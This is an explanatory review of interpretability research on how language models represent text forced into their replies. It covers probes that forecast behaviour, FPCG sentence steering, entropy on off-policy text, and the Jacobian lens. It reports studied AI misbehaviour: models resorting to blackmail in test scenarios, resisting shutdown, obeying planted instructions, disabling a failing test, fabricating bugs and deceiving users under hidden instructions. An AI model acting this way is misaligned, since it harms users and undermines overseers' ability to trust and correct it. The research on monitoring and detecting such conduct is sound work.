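If a researcher prefills a model's responses with refusals and agreements and trains a probe to tell them apart, the labels record what the researcher wrote. The probe can score perfectly by recognising the forced words, so a perfect score is no evidence that it can predict what the model would have chosen to say.

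Resampling after the forced text would produce better labels, but they would still describe how the model continues from words it might never have chosen. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that this matters in scenarios where reasoning models consider blackmail. Inserting handwritten sentences or sentences from other runs into the reasoning, to express doubt or an ethical concern for example, had little effect on how often the model resorted to blackmail. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A probe trained on edited reasoning could therefore learn the wrong relation between what the text expresses and what the model goes on to do.

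### Steering by choosing sentences

Kortukov and colleagues also use their forecasts to steer a model without altering its activations. In Future Probe Controlled Generation (FPCG), the model writes ten candidates for its next sentence. A small neural-network probe makes a forecast for each candidate, which serves as its score. The software keeps the candidate with the highest score, or the lowest if the aim is to suppress the behaviour, and repeats this until the response is complete.

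The effects on the DeepSeek model were large. The table gives the percentage of responses that showed each behaviour.

| Behaviour | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a smaller reward sooner | 5.1 | 46.2 | 88.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 15.1 | 43.1 | 81.2 |
| Resisting shutdown | 22.6 | 47.0 | 78.1 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 29.0 | 70.2 | 89.5 |
| Obeying a planted instruction | 28.2 | 61.6 | 82.1 |
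| Siding with the poster | 13.8 | 69.7 | 93.9 |

FPCG had less effect on other combinations. Qwen3-14B followed planted instructions in 79.3% of unsteered runs, and FPCG could only lower that to 72.7% or raise it to 87.7%.

Kortukov and colleagues compared FPCG with ordinary activation steering along a difference of means taken from final answers. On the DeepSeek model, they considered only steering strengths that spoiled the format of fewer than 10% of additional responses. Within that limit, the two methods changed behaviour by similar amounts. Activation steering raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, in 9 of 12 cases, and FPCG raised it in one. On GPT-OSS 20B, activation steering was stronger for three behaviours but broke nearly all the output for the other three, where FPCG still worked. On QwQ-32B, activation steering was usually stronger.

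FPCG's advantage in quality comes partly from its design, since every candidate is a sentence the model has just sampled. Even with FPCG, 15% of the DeepSeek model's responses were unusable when steered towards siding with the poster, as were 18% of GPT-OSS 20B's when steered towards wealth-seeking. FPCG also uses prediction features instead of detection features and chooses between sentences instead of pushing on the activations, so the comparison can't show which change preserved the quality.

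FPCG also forces the model's output, but only weakly. Choosing among ten samples can make a given sentence at most ten times as likely (an increase of 2.3 nats), whereas a prefill can be text that the model had almost no chance of writing. But these factors multiply across sentences, so after thirty of them the response may be one that the model would almost never have produced by itself.

FPCG's success also does not show that the model uses its prediction features. The probe only selects among candidate sentences, and the selected text may produce the rest of the effect. A good enough reader of those sentences might choose just as well without access to any activations.

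### Activations against the written reasoning

Kortukov and colleagues compared their probes with random and constant forecasts, so their results don't show how much a reader of the same text could have predicted. *Reasoning Theater* adds that comparison for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. It tests three ways of predicting a model's final multiple-choice answer partway through its reasoning: a probe that learns which tokens to weight, a forced early answer, and another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text so far. On questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate long before Gemini was. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate.

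The early lead on recall questions may partly reflect the reader's instructions. The reader was told to give no answer unless the reasoning pointed to one, so it measured whether the model had revealed its answer. A reader allowed to solve easy questions itself might have predicted the answer from the start.

Even strong models can miss information in the text they read. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a copy of a reasoning model to read one finished run and forecast how often the original model would repeat its answer. The training labels came from ten runs per prompt. The trained copy forecast better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same reasoning. So when a probe beats a frontier model that reads the text, a better-trained reader may still be able to find the information there.

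Sarfati makes the comparison for a coding agent in *Reading an impending file overwrite inside GLM-5.3-Flash*, a 2026 report from the interpretability company Goodfire. The agent worked on real GitHub issues and could act only through a command line. After each command, software compared the repository with a snapshot from the start of the episode and labelled the command an overwrite if any original file had changed or was missing. The 300 episodes contained 7,914 commands and 546 overwrites.

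In an earlier version, the agent also had an editing tool. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.981, but knowing only which tool came next gave 0.959, because the agent made almost all its changes with the editor. Sarfati therefore removed the editor and paired each overwrite with a harmless command of the same type from a similar stage of another episode. The probe then had to distinguish, say, a Python script that changes a repository file from one that doesn't.

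The probe reads the activation at the token that opens a tool call, before the agent has written any of the command. On 350 matched commands from four repositories kept out of training, it scored 0.986. A classifier given only the stage of the episode, the length of the prompt and whether the agent had written any reasoning scored 0.576.

The agent had written reasoning before 156 of these commands. On those, the probe scored 0.994. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.893 from reading the reasoning, and a classifier based on word counts scored the same. At the same false-alarm rate, the probe caught 97% of overwrites and Claude caught 9%. That rate was one false alarm among 92 harmless commands, so this comparison is much less certain than the comparison of scores. The agent wrote no reasoning before the other 194 commands, and the probe still scored 0.978 on them.

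Claude was at a disadvantage, however, because it saw only the latest reasoning and a paragraph about the setting, while the probe read the agent's activations, which draw on the whole episode through the KV cache. Before one overwrite, the agent wrote only that it had run its script from the wrong directory and should run it again. Claude, which had never seen the script, put the chance of an overwrite at 20%, but the probe flagged it. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a reader that has the full transcript.

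The signal was strongest just before the tool call. A probe trained one token before the call scored 0.962 when applied one token earlier, 0.919 four tokens earlier and 0.771 sixteen tokens earlier. The agent may have decided only in those last tokens, but a probe trained at a single position may also perform poorly at earlier ones, as Kortukov and colleagues' detection probe did.

The agent had permission to make every overwrite in the test. In 100 of the 300 episodes, it was told to leave existing files alone. It issued 2,110 commands in those episodes and never broke the rule, so the test could not show whether a forbidden overwrite would look the same in the activations.

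At the threshold Sarfati proposes for a monitor, the probe missed 11 of 177 overwrites, mostly indirect ones, such as running a script that the agent had written several turns earlier. It also raised five false alarms among 175 matched harmless commands. Most of these were attempted edits that failed, for instance because the text to be replaced wasn't in the file. They were labeled harmless because no file changed, but the probe had correctly predicted what the agent was about to try.

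## How a model's predictions change when it reads text it did not write

When someone else has written part of a post-trained model's reply, the model's predictions for the rest of it usually become less certain. G. and Lindsey measured this effect in several experiments and interpret it as a sign that the model implicitly recognizes its own text. If they are right, forced text affects every later prediction, whether or not the model mentions it.

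### Entropy and surprise

Output entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and natural logarithms give a result in nats. The surprise of the token that actually comes next is S = −log p. In the earlier example, a model gave probabilities of 0.70 to No, 0.24 to Unsure and 0.06 to Yes. The surprises of these answers are 0.36, 1.43 and 2.81 nats. Entropy is the average surprise, weighted by probability:

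0.70 × 0.36 + 0.24 × 1.43 + 0.06 × 2.81 ≈ 0.76 nats

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) converts entropy into an effective number of options by taking its exponential. Here that gives about 2.1, so the model is roughly as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

When a model samples from its own probabilities, the average surprise of its tokens therefore equals the average entropy of its predictions. Forced text can be more surprising than that (a forced Yes) or less (a forced No). A token's surprise and the entropy of the next prediction are separate quantities, so only an experiment can show whether a surprising token makes the next prediction less certain.

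### Each model on its own and others' answers

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct has a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text, equivalent to barely more than one plausible next token and nearly six. But the two kinds of text also differ in genre and format, and format alone affects entropy. Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Format* that wrapping the same instruction in a chat template lowers entropy early in the reply.

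G. and Lindsey therefore compared answers to the same 20 questions, such as "How do vaccines work?", from five post-trained models: Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B. They put each answer in the assistant's turn, had every model read it, and averaged the entropy over the tokens. Each model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If the cause had been that one model wrote the most predictable prose, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

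The Llama model also read the answers in the user's turn and with no chat format. Its entropy was lowest on its own answers in all three conditions, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. The base version of Llama had nearly the same entropy on the answers regardless of who wrote them, so the post-trained model's answers are not easier to predict in general. But the base model wrote none of these answers, so this comparison can't show whether a base model also has lower entropy on its own text.

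The effect was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion. The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, with on-policy entropy 3 to 4 times lower than off-policy entropy across model families and sizes. That ratio cannot apply to the smallest models when their own answers are compared with other models' answers, because the two entropies are about equal. The gap in the largest models is an average over whole answers, and the entropy at single tokens varies by more than that. G. and Lindsey do not report how often entropy would correctly identify the author of a single passage.

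### Training stages and personas

OLMo-3 32B is useful for studying where the effect comes from because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. G. and Lindsey had each version read its own answers and those of the five models above.

| Version | Entropy on its own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After supervised fine-tuning (imitating example replies) | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher elsewhere |
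| After direct preference optimisation (learning from pairs of better and worse replies) | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | Gap somewhat wider, mostly outside the assistant's turn |

The first two stages of post-training do not require the model to learn from its own samples, so a model can apparently acquire the effect without training on its own output. G. and Lindsey suggest a cascade in which training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, its own text then contains fewer surprises, and this makes it more confident still.

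Some of the growing gap may simply come from OLMo writing more formulaic answers, since its own answers changed from stage to stage while the other models' answers stayed the same. Post-training tends to make a model's text more predictable. Yang and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning cut the effective number of options per token by 42.3% when an earlier OLMo-2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote stories. The base model's rambling answers may also be hard for any model to predict, which could hide a small advantage on its own text. Having an unrelated model read each version's answers would test both explanations.

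The persona experiments show that a model's entropy on a text depends on the personas used to write and read it, as well as on which model wrote it. When all five models were told to play a pirate, or a scientist, each still had its lowest entropy on its own text. G. and Lindsey then had the Llama model write under one of eight personas and read the result under another. Entropy was lower when the two personas matched, and lowest when both were the default Assistant. The weights were identical throughout, so changing the instructions is enough to raise a model's entropy on its own text.

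This unfamiliarity fades as the model reads more of the text. In a companion paper, *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had the Llama model answer a question about looking at the stars as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then read each reply under a plain "helpful assistant" instruction. Over the first 20 tokens, average surprise was two to three times as high as under the original instruction, but by token 80 the gap had narrowed considerably. The model seems to infer what kind of speaker is talking and adjust its predictions. The end of a long prefill may therefore surprise the model much less than the beginning, even if the model would never have written the text.

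### From surprise to entropy

If surprise drives entropy, a run of unsurprising tokens should make a model increasingly certain. Sampling at low temperatures favours likely tokens, so surprise is lower than entropy on average. G. and Lindsey found that the base Llama model's entropy falls as it writes at low temperatures but stays roughly flat at temperature 1.

Yang and colleagues produced the opposite effect by replacing the beginning of a model's text with random tokens. Entropy jumped at that point in both base and post-trained models, then fell again as the models kept writing, although one Qwen model behaved differently. Random tokens disturb a model much more than a fluent prefill does, but the experiment changes only the source of the preceding text.

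G. and Lindsey also measured the effect of single tokens. They took a fixed context, recorded the entropy H of the model's prediction, appended one token and recorded the new entropy H′. They repeated this with tokens from twenty ranks of the original prediction, from the most likely to the improbable. The results roughly fitted a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

The left side is the relative change in entropy. The fraction on the right is the relative excess surprise, which is the amount by which the token's surprise exceeded its expected value, as a share of H. The slope a measures how strongly entropy responds to excess surprise. The intercept β is the relative change in entropy after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

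The table applies this formula to the Yes/No example, where H is 0.76 nats. The slope of 0.2 and the two intercepts are invented for illustration.

| Token appended | Relative excess surprise | New entropy if β = 0 | New entropy if β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | −0.53 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Unsure | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| Yes | 2.70 | 1.17 | 0.79 |

With an intercept of zero, the increases and decreases in entropy cancel out over the model's own samples, so average entropy stays at 0.76. With an intercept of −0.5, average entropy halves. A forced Yes still leaves the model much less certain than a forced No would, but entropy barely rises above its starting value.

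The slope was similar for the post-trained Llama model in chats and for both the post-trained and base models on web text. The intercept was near zero for both models on web text but strongly negative for the post-trained model in chats. So the base model already loses certainty after surprising tokens. The post-trained model does too, but in chats it also becomes more certain after ordinary tokens.

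However, G. and Lindsey measured the chat condition only at the start of the reply. The first word of a reply may settle its format and opening phrase, which would reduce entropy more than a typical word in the middle of a web page does. Measurements in the middle of chat replies would show whether the negative intercept persists. The slope may also be partly an artifact of dividing both sides of the equation by H. Pooling contexts with different values of H can create a positive slope even where surprise has no effect, although varying the token within each context reduces this problem.

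Steering provides evidence that does not depend on the fitted line. G. and Lindsey binned the Llama model's activations by the surprise of the incoming token and averaged each bin. Steering towards the high-surprise averages raised output entropy, and steering towards the low-surprise ones lowered it. The size of each change roughly matched the gap between the bins in nats. When they binned activations by output entropy instead, the bins spanned 0.93 nats, but steering across that whole range changed output entropy by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text.

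The surprise steering covered layers 0 to 39, while the entropy steering covered only layers 4 to 20, though it pushed three times as far relative to each bin's distance from the mean. The entropy representation steered in those layers barely affects output entropy, but one in later layers could still matter. G. also found that steering the Llama model along a related direction, for the entropy of the prediction one position later, raised the probability that it claimed a human-written summary as its own from 0.16 to about 0.99.

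These representations also change direction depending on who wrote the text. G. and Lindsey gave the Llama model conversations in the same chat format, with the assistant's turns written either by the model itself or by a much smaller Qwen model. The directions that encoded entropy and surprise in one case were nearly at right angles to those in the other. A linear probe for uncertainty trained on a model's own replies could therefore give wrong estimates after a prefill, even though the activations still contain the information. This result does not show whether probes for answers or behaviours have the same weakness, but it is a reason to test them on forced text before relying on them there.

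### Topics chosen in advance

The experiments so far concern uncertainty about the next token. A model can also be uncertain about its topic, and G. and Lindsey call this uncertainty semantic entropy. They wrote eight pairs of prompts. Each pair has an open version, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and a specific one, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting". The other pairs covered sports, chemical elements, art forms, technologies, historical figures, philosophers and inventions.

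G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each open prompt at temperature 1 from the base and post-trained Llama models. In all eight domains, the post-trained model named fewer distinct topics than the base model, and its most common topic made up a larger share of its replies. They conclude that the post-trained model commits to a topic before the first output token.

If all 50 replies chose the same food, the model would almost certainly choose that food at least 90% of the time, and the prompt would be enough to predict it. But the samples alone would not show that the model chose before reaching the food's name, because it could make the same choice at that point every time. The paper's cache-patching experiments provide better evidence of a stored choice.

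Such a choice may also not be specific to the model. When Yun and colleagues requested a random news item 1,024 times, the results were overwhelmingly about science with the chat template but covered a wide range of subjects with a plain prompt. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) describes fourteen models that, with chat templates, largely converge on two metaphors for time, a river and a weaver. A prefill written by another model may therefore be on the same topic the forced model would have chosen.

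### Prefills on another topic

G. and Lindsey next forced the topic. They took the opening words of the model's reply to each specific prompt, such as "Haggis is", and placed them after either that prompt (on-policy) or the open one (off-policy, usually on a topic the model would not have picked). They then generated ten continuations in each condition and measured the average entropy over tokens 6 to 300.

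The post-trained model had higher entropy after the off-policy prefill in every domain, according to the caption of the results figure. One sentence in the body text gives the opposite direction, but it probably swaps the two conditions, because the paper's abstract, section title and discussion all agree with the caption.

In the base model the effect reversed, and entropy was lower when the prefill followed the open prompt. G. and Lindsey suggest that the prefill narrows a question that would otherwise allow many answers. That would explain a drop compared with the open prompt alone, but not why entropy was lower than after the specific prompt, which names the same topic and precedes the same prefill.

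The result for the post-trained model fits the idea that the prefill conflicts with a planned topic, but other differences could also raise entropy. An open prompt may lead to less predictable explanations whatever the topic, and "Haggis is" may be an odd way to begin a reply to "Think of a food". A better comparison would keep the open prompt and vary only the prefill's topic. If the model usually chose honey, for example, "Honey is" should raise entropy much less than "Haggis is". G. and Lindsey do not report that comparison.

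Even a clear rise in entropy would not identify the topic the model would have written about. Suppose one model would have written about honey and another about pizza, and "Haggis is" raises the entropy of both models' predictions by 0.2 nats. The increase shows that haggis was unexpected, but it can't be used to tell honey from pizza. That requires a measurement that differs between the two, such as the output of a probe at the last token of the prompt.

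### Other causes of high and low entropy

Entropy is also an unreliable sign that someone has forced the text, because both expected and unexpected text can come from any source. G. found that the Llama model has very low entropy on famous passages, such as the Declaration of Independence, but almost never labels them as its own output. In a simulated agent task, Yang and colleagues found that entropy rose when news from the environment disrupted the agent's plan, although nobody had tampered with the agent's own output.

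Forced words can also lower entropy. In another of Yang and colleagues' experiments, a base Llama model wrote most of a reply, but whenever its prediction of the next word was uncertain, a smaller post-trained model supplied the word. A few of these words, mostly near the start, moved the base model into the low-entropy style typical of assistants. A prefill that opens a familiar routine could also lower a model's entropy, even if the model would otherwise have written something else.

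Behaviour that looks like self-recognition may likewise depend partly on predictability. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models acting as judges favour text with low perplexity whether or not they wrote it. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, limits the comparison to the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity for each judge. Judges still had a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on a coding benchmark, but only 1.03 on a medical one (values above 1 indicate self-preference). Predictability may therefore explain nearly all of the bias on the medical benchmark but leave a substantial part unexplained on the coding one.

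The rise in entropy matters to anyone who uses prefills to study behaviour, even if it reveals nothing about what the model would have said. When a model's predictions are more spread out, its continuations vary more, so a behaviour can become more or less frequent for reasons unrelated to what the forced words mean. G. and Lindsey warn that a model prefilled with a desirable chain of thought is in an unfamiliar state, which complicates using prefills in training and evaluation as well as in deliberate attacks.

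The mismatch can also weaken the effect of the forced text. In Macar and colleagues' blackmail scenarios, about a quarter of the foreign sentences had no visible effect even on the nearby reasoning, compared with 11% of the sentences the model had produced at that point. Wang and colleagues found that models often return to their usual answer after a prefill without identifying it as foreign. Researchers can reduce this distortion by choosing the inserted text from the model's own samples, but they can then test only openings that the model has a realistic chance of writing.

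## What is represented when a model is made to state an option it rejects

Entropy is a single number and doesn't show what else the model has computed about forced text. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic described a tool that turns an activation into a ranked list of words. When they forced Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose an option it had rejected, the word BUT ranked high in the list. The model then argued for the forced option in almost nine out of ten cases.

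### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced the tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It refines an older method, the logit lens, which multiplies an activation from a middle layer by the unembedding matrix as if it came from the last layer. Every layer adds to the same running vector, so this works reasonably well near the end of the network. In earlier layers the model stores concepts along different directions, and the logit lens often returns fragments. On a prompt that required the model to think of Mars and then of the colour red, its top entries below layer 58 included "vah" and "valea". (The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

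The J-lens corrects for the change of directions. Suppose someone alters the activation h at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final-layer vector at position t and at later positions t′. For tiny changes this relationship is linear, so a matrix of slopes, called the Jacobian, describes it completely. Each entry gives the change in one number of the final vector per unit change in one number of the earlier vector. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices:

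J_ℓ = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t ]

The average runs over starting positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. It yields one fixed matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researcher applies that matrix and then the model's usual last steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling normally applied before it. The formula gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the top tokens are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens.

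That average separates a disposition from the word the model is about to write. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", for example, the model has to work out that the animal is a spider. Strengthening the spider component of its activation mainly makes "8" more likely here, but would promote other words in other contexts. In an invented example, strengthening it raises "8" by 2 points and "spider" by 1 in this context, "web" by 2 and "spider" by 1 in another, and "spider" by 2 in a third. On average, "spider" gains 1.33 points and the other two words gain 0.67 each. The lens therefore ranks "spider" first, although the next word is "8".

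Gurnee and colleagues found "spider" in the middle layers on this prompt. When they swapped its direction for the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Similar swaps changed the answer as intended on 70% of 50 two-step questions, so at least some of the directions the lens finds affect what the model does.

A rival method, the tuned lens, fits a map at each layer to match the model's final prediction. On prompts like this one, it tends to skip the intermediate step and show the answer. Neel Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, explains the difference in *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*. A fitted map learns everything that usually goes with a concept, including conclusions the model has yet to compute in later layers. An infinitesimal nudge is too small to trigger that further processing, so its effects reflect what the activation contains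 now. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) mathematically relates the averaged Jacobian to the best linear readout and works out how nonlinear and non-Gaussian behaviour makes them differ.

The J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as an advantage because they built the J-lens to expose intermediate steps. But it also means that a J-lens list is not a reliable forecast of the reply.

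The lens has other limits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that the lens's lists are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth of Sonnet 4.5. Earlier lists are noisy, and later ones collapse towards the next token. The lens can name only concepts that have a single token, so blackmail appears as "black", and it cannot show how the concepts on a list relate to each other. Nanda expects false positives and considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. A reader who commented on the review had tested whether the lens could detect when a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a hint without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 against 0.690 for weighted word counts, a smaller difference than the margin the reader had set in advance.

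### Prefilling the rejected option

For the preference experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of "world states" with no obvious or universally accepted right answer, such as improving animal welfare and keeping food costs low. Where the model expressed a clear preference, they prefilled its reply with the other option. They ran three controls with different prefills:

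- the option that the model prefers
- the wrong preference for somebody else, such as a cost-of-living campaigner opting to raise food costs
- a factual error, such as the wrong capital city

They also gave the same prefills to the base model. In each case they applied the lens immediately after the forced choice, "Option A" or "Option B", and measured how much probability it gave to BUT and other words of conflict.

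In the post-trained model, BUT was much stronger after a rejected option than in any control, and much stronger than in the base model on the same prefills. Only BUT was distinctive of a conflict with the model's own preferences. Words such as "false", "despite" and "although" were also common, but in both models they appeared after factual errors and wrong third-person preferences too.

The text that followed showed almost no sign of this conflict. In 88% of cases the model argued for the option it had rejected, and in 11% it ended its turn. In the one remaining case it backtracked and said it had no preferences. It never argued for the option it had originally chosen.

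After factual errors and wrong third-person preferences, the model defended the prefilled answer only 3% of the time. In nearly all other cases, it corrected itself or ended its turn. The paper combines those two outcomes, so it does not show how often the model explicitly corrected itself. The fair comparison is therefore between the rates of defending the prefilled answer, 3% and 88%.

### What BUT predicts

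In conditions where BUT was stronger, the model openly disagreed less. A monitor that treated BUT as a sign that the model was about to reverse its choice would have been wrong in almost every preference case. The activation carried something like an objection, but once the model could write freely, it continued in line with the forced text.

One possible reason is that the model can correct a prefilled wrong capital by stating the right one, whereas people can make a reasonable case for either animal welfare or cheap food. A reply that begins by choosing one of these normally goes on to defend it. The continuation may then depend more on what can sensibly follow the forced words than on how strongly they conflict with the model's preference.

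BUT also does not reveal exactly what the model would have said, because it identifies neither the preferred option nor a reason for preferring it. Someone can infer the preferred option if they know that there are only two and that BUT marks the rejected one, but with five options, four candidates would remain. Even for two options, the paper reports average strengths for each condition but no error rate for single cases, and it includes only pairs on which the model had a clear preference. The position just before the prefill remains a better place to look for the model's choice.

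BUT may also reflect a concession, which is milder than an objection. Writers defending a weak position often concede points to the other side, so the model might be about to write "but this is a difficult trade-off". The preferred-option control makes general hedging an unlikely explanation, because its questions are equally contestable. However, the model may still hedge more when it has to defend its less preferred option. Comparing how many concessions the two sets of arguments contain would help settle this.

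The experiment also doesn't show whether the objection represented by BUT affects the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues did not remove the BUT direction to see whether the model would defend the forced option even more often, or strengthen it to see whether the model would backtrack. They do make such interventions elsewhere in the paper, including one on words linked to evaluation awareness. They also do not report whether BUT was stronger in the 11% of cases where the model stopped. The model may also have recomputed its preference after the forced choice instead of retrieving a stored one.

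### Recovering an answer and recovering a premise

In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Ni and Zou tried to recover the replaced answer itself. A coordinator told a model which multiple-choice letter to report regardless of its own answer, and they read the model's activation where it stated the letter. At the layer they had chosen in advance, the model's own letter ranked first in 0 of 1,000 cases. Other layers might have done better, but the result shows that a required answer can thoroughly displace the preferred one at the point of output.

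Ni and Zou had more success with a premise behind the answer. A model asked for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located has to identify the country as Spain before it can answer Madrid. After the model had answered such questions correctly, three scripted agents all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome, and the model answered again. Ni and Zou then checked whether the J-lens ranked the premise (here, Spain), which nobody had mentioned, among the top 100 tokens just as the model began its second answer.

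The table covers the cases where the model gave in. A score of 1 would mean that the premise was always in the top 100 and an unrelated control never was. The last column shows the results when the researchers hid the model's first answer from it.

| Model | Gave in, first answer visible | Premise score, first answer visible | Premise score, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 0.43 |
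| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 0.03 | 0.25 |

The score of 0.85 is based on only about 53 cases, or 8% of 668 questions. The same model gave in on 89% of questions when its first answer was hidden, so its two scores come from very different sets of cases.

The premise was readable even when the model could not see its first answer, so the model must be able to compute it from the question while stating something incompatible with it. This is evidence of recomputation, which doesn't require the model to remember answering Madrid. Ni and Zou also strengthened the premise's direction to see whether the original answer would return. It did in the two Qwen models but not in Gemma, even though the premise was about as readable in Gemma as in the larger Qwen model. BUT may also be readable without influencing the reply.

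These models wrote the wrong answer themselves in response to social pressure, so the experiment doesn't directly test prefilling. But it suggests looking for the facts an answer depends on when the answer itself can no longer be read from the activations.

### Text that is out of character

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used longer forced text. They replayed 12 conversations to Sonnet 4.5, each about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens long, in which the assistant gradually drifts away from Claude's usual behaviour. A different base model had written the conversations. They also told Sonnet 4.5 to play 40 characters, including a cynic, a demon and a poet. For comparison, they used prompts that simply identified the assistant as Claude.

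They applied the lens at the word "Assistant", which opens each of the model's turns. The words "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly there in the drifting conversations and the roleplay, but not under the ordinary Claude prompts. Neither word ever ranked highly in the base model on the same transcripts. Simple copying from the transcripts can't explain this, because "disclaimer" never appears in them and "fiction" appears only rarely.

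Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the post-trained model tracking that it is playing a character other than Claude, and assessing the coming reply as a departure from what it would say by default. If so, a model can register that its earlier turns are out of character before it starts the next one. However, the same two words appear both when a system prompt openly requests a character and when somebody has inserted foreign turns, so they may show that the text is unlike Claude without identifying who wrote it. They also contain nothing of the reply Claude would have given, so they look more like features for detecting out-of-character text than for predicting that reply.

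### A thought that the model was told to avoid

Gurnee and colleagues also asked the model to copy a fixed sentence about a painting while not thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a matching condition, they asked it to think about the concept while copying. Both the base and post-trained models copied the sentence perfectly every time, so someone reading only the output could not have told the conditions apart.

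Across 40 concepts, the forbidden concept reached the top five words of the lens at some point in nearly every trial. In the post-trained model, a word beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93% of trials and "damn" in 82%, compared with 17% and 30% in the base model. None of these words appeared in either model when the instruction was to think about the concept.

In *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, Anthropic writes that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails". In the full paper, Gurnee and colleagues only tentatively call the result a trace of metacognition, and describe this interpretation as more speculative than those for preferences and roleplay. They have shown that the words depend on the instruction to suppress a thought, but not that failing to suppress the thought causes the words.

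The design makes these possibilities hard to separate because suppression almost never worked. If the model had succeeded on half the trials, the researchers could have checked whether "damn" appeared mainly when it failed. Varying the wording of the instruction might help separate the possibilities. In related experiments, merely mentioning a concept made it appear in the lens on most trials, and forbidding the model to think about it made little difference. Calling the concept irrelevant to the task made it appear much less often.

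This experiment did not force the model's output, so the copied sentence was what the model would say, yet "damn" still appeared in the J-lens list. A J-lens list describes the words an activation would promote on average over many contexts, and some of them may have almost no chance of appearing in the present one. So when the output is forced, a word in the list may not be one the model would otherwise have written.

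### Training the answer to a question nobody asks

The J-lens finds representations of words that a model could say. If the model also reasons with these representations, changing what it would say about a situation should change how it acts in that situation. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with counterfactual reflection training. "Counterfactual" here refers to an answer the model would give if someone interrupted it with a question, not to the output it would have produced without forcing.

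The researchers started with ten thousand tasks from Anthropic's reinforcement learning environments. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked on each task until they interrupted it at a random turn and added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce a good answer, they showed the model twenty principles from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and asked it to apply the relevant ones to the task. In one example, the model had silenced a failing test by replacing a function with a line that did nothing useful, and in its reflection it identified this as deceptive.

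The researchers then removed the principles from the text and fine-tuned the model to write the reflection from the task and the question alone. Only the reflection counted towards the training objective, so the model received no direct training on how to carry out the tasks.

They tested the result on two benchmarks, neither of which includes a request for a reflection. The first has 27 long transcripts in which an agent fails to find a software bug, plants one in the code and then has to summarise its progress. The second has 100 short roleplays in which the system prompt contains a hidden instruction to deceive the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to earn higher fees. An AI grader scored each response from 0 (honest) to 1 (openly dishonest or deceptive).

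After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more prominent in the lens before the model began its reply. To test whether they mattered, the researchers removed the directions for these and related words from both the original and the trained model, 176 on the first benchmark and 63 on the second.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Score with directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
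| Fabricated bugs | Original | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fabricated bugs | Reflection-trained | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | Original | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Hidden instructions | Reflection-trained | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On fabricated bugs, removing the directions reduced the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, while the original model's score stayed the same. This is good evidence that the improvement depended on these directions. On hidden instructions, the trained model lost more than half of its gain, but the original model also got worse. The trained model's advantage fell only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of the effect of training remained. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the rest depends on concepts outside their word list or on changes that the lens doesn't detect.

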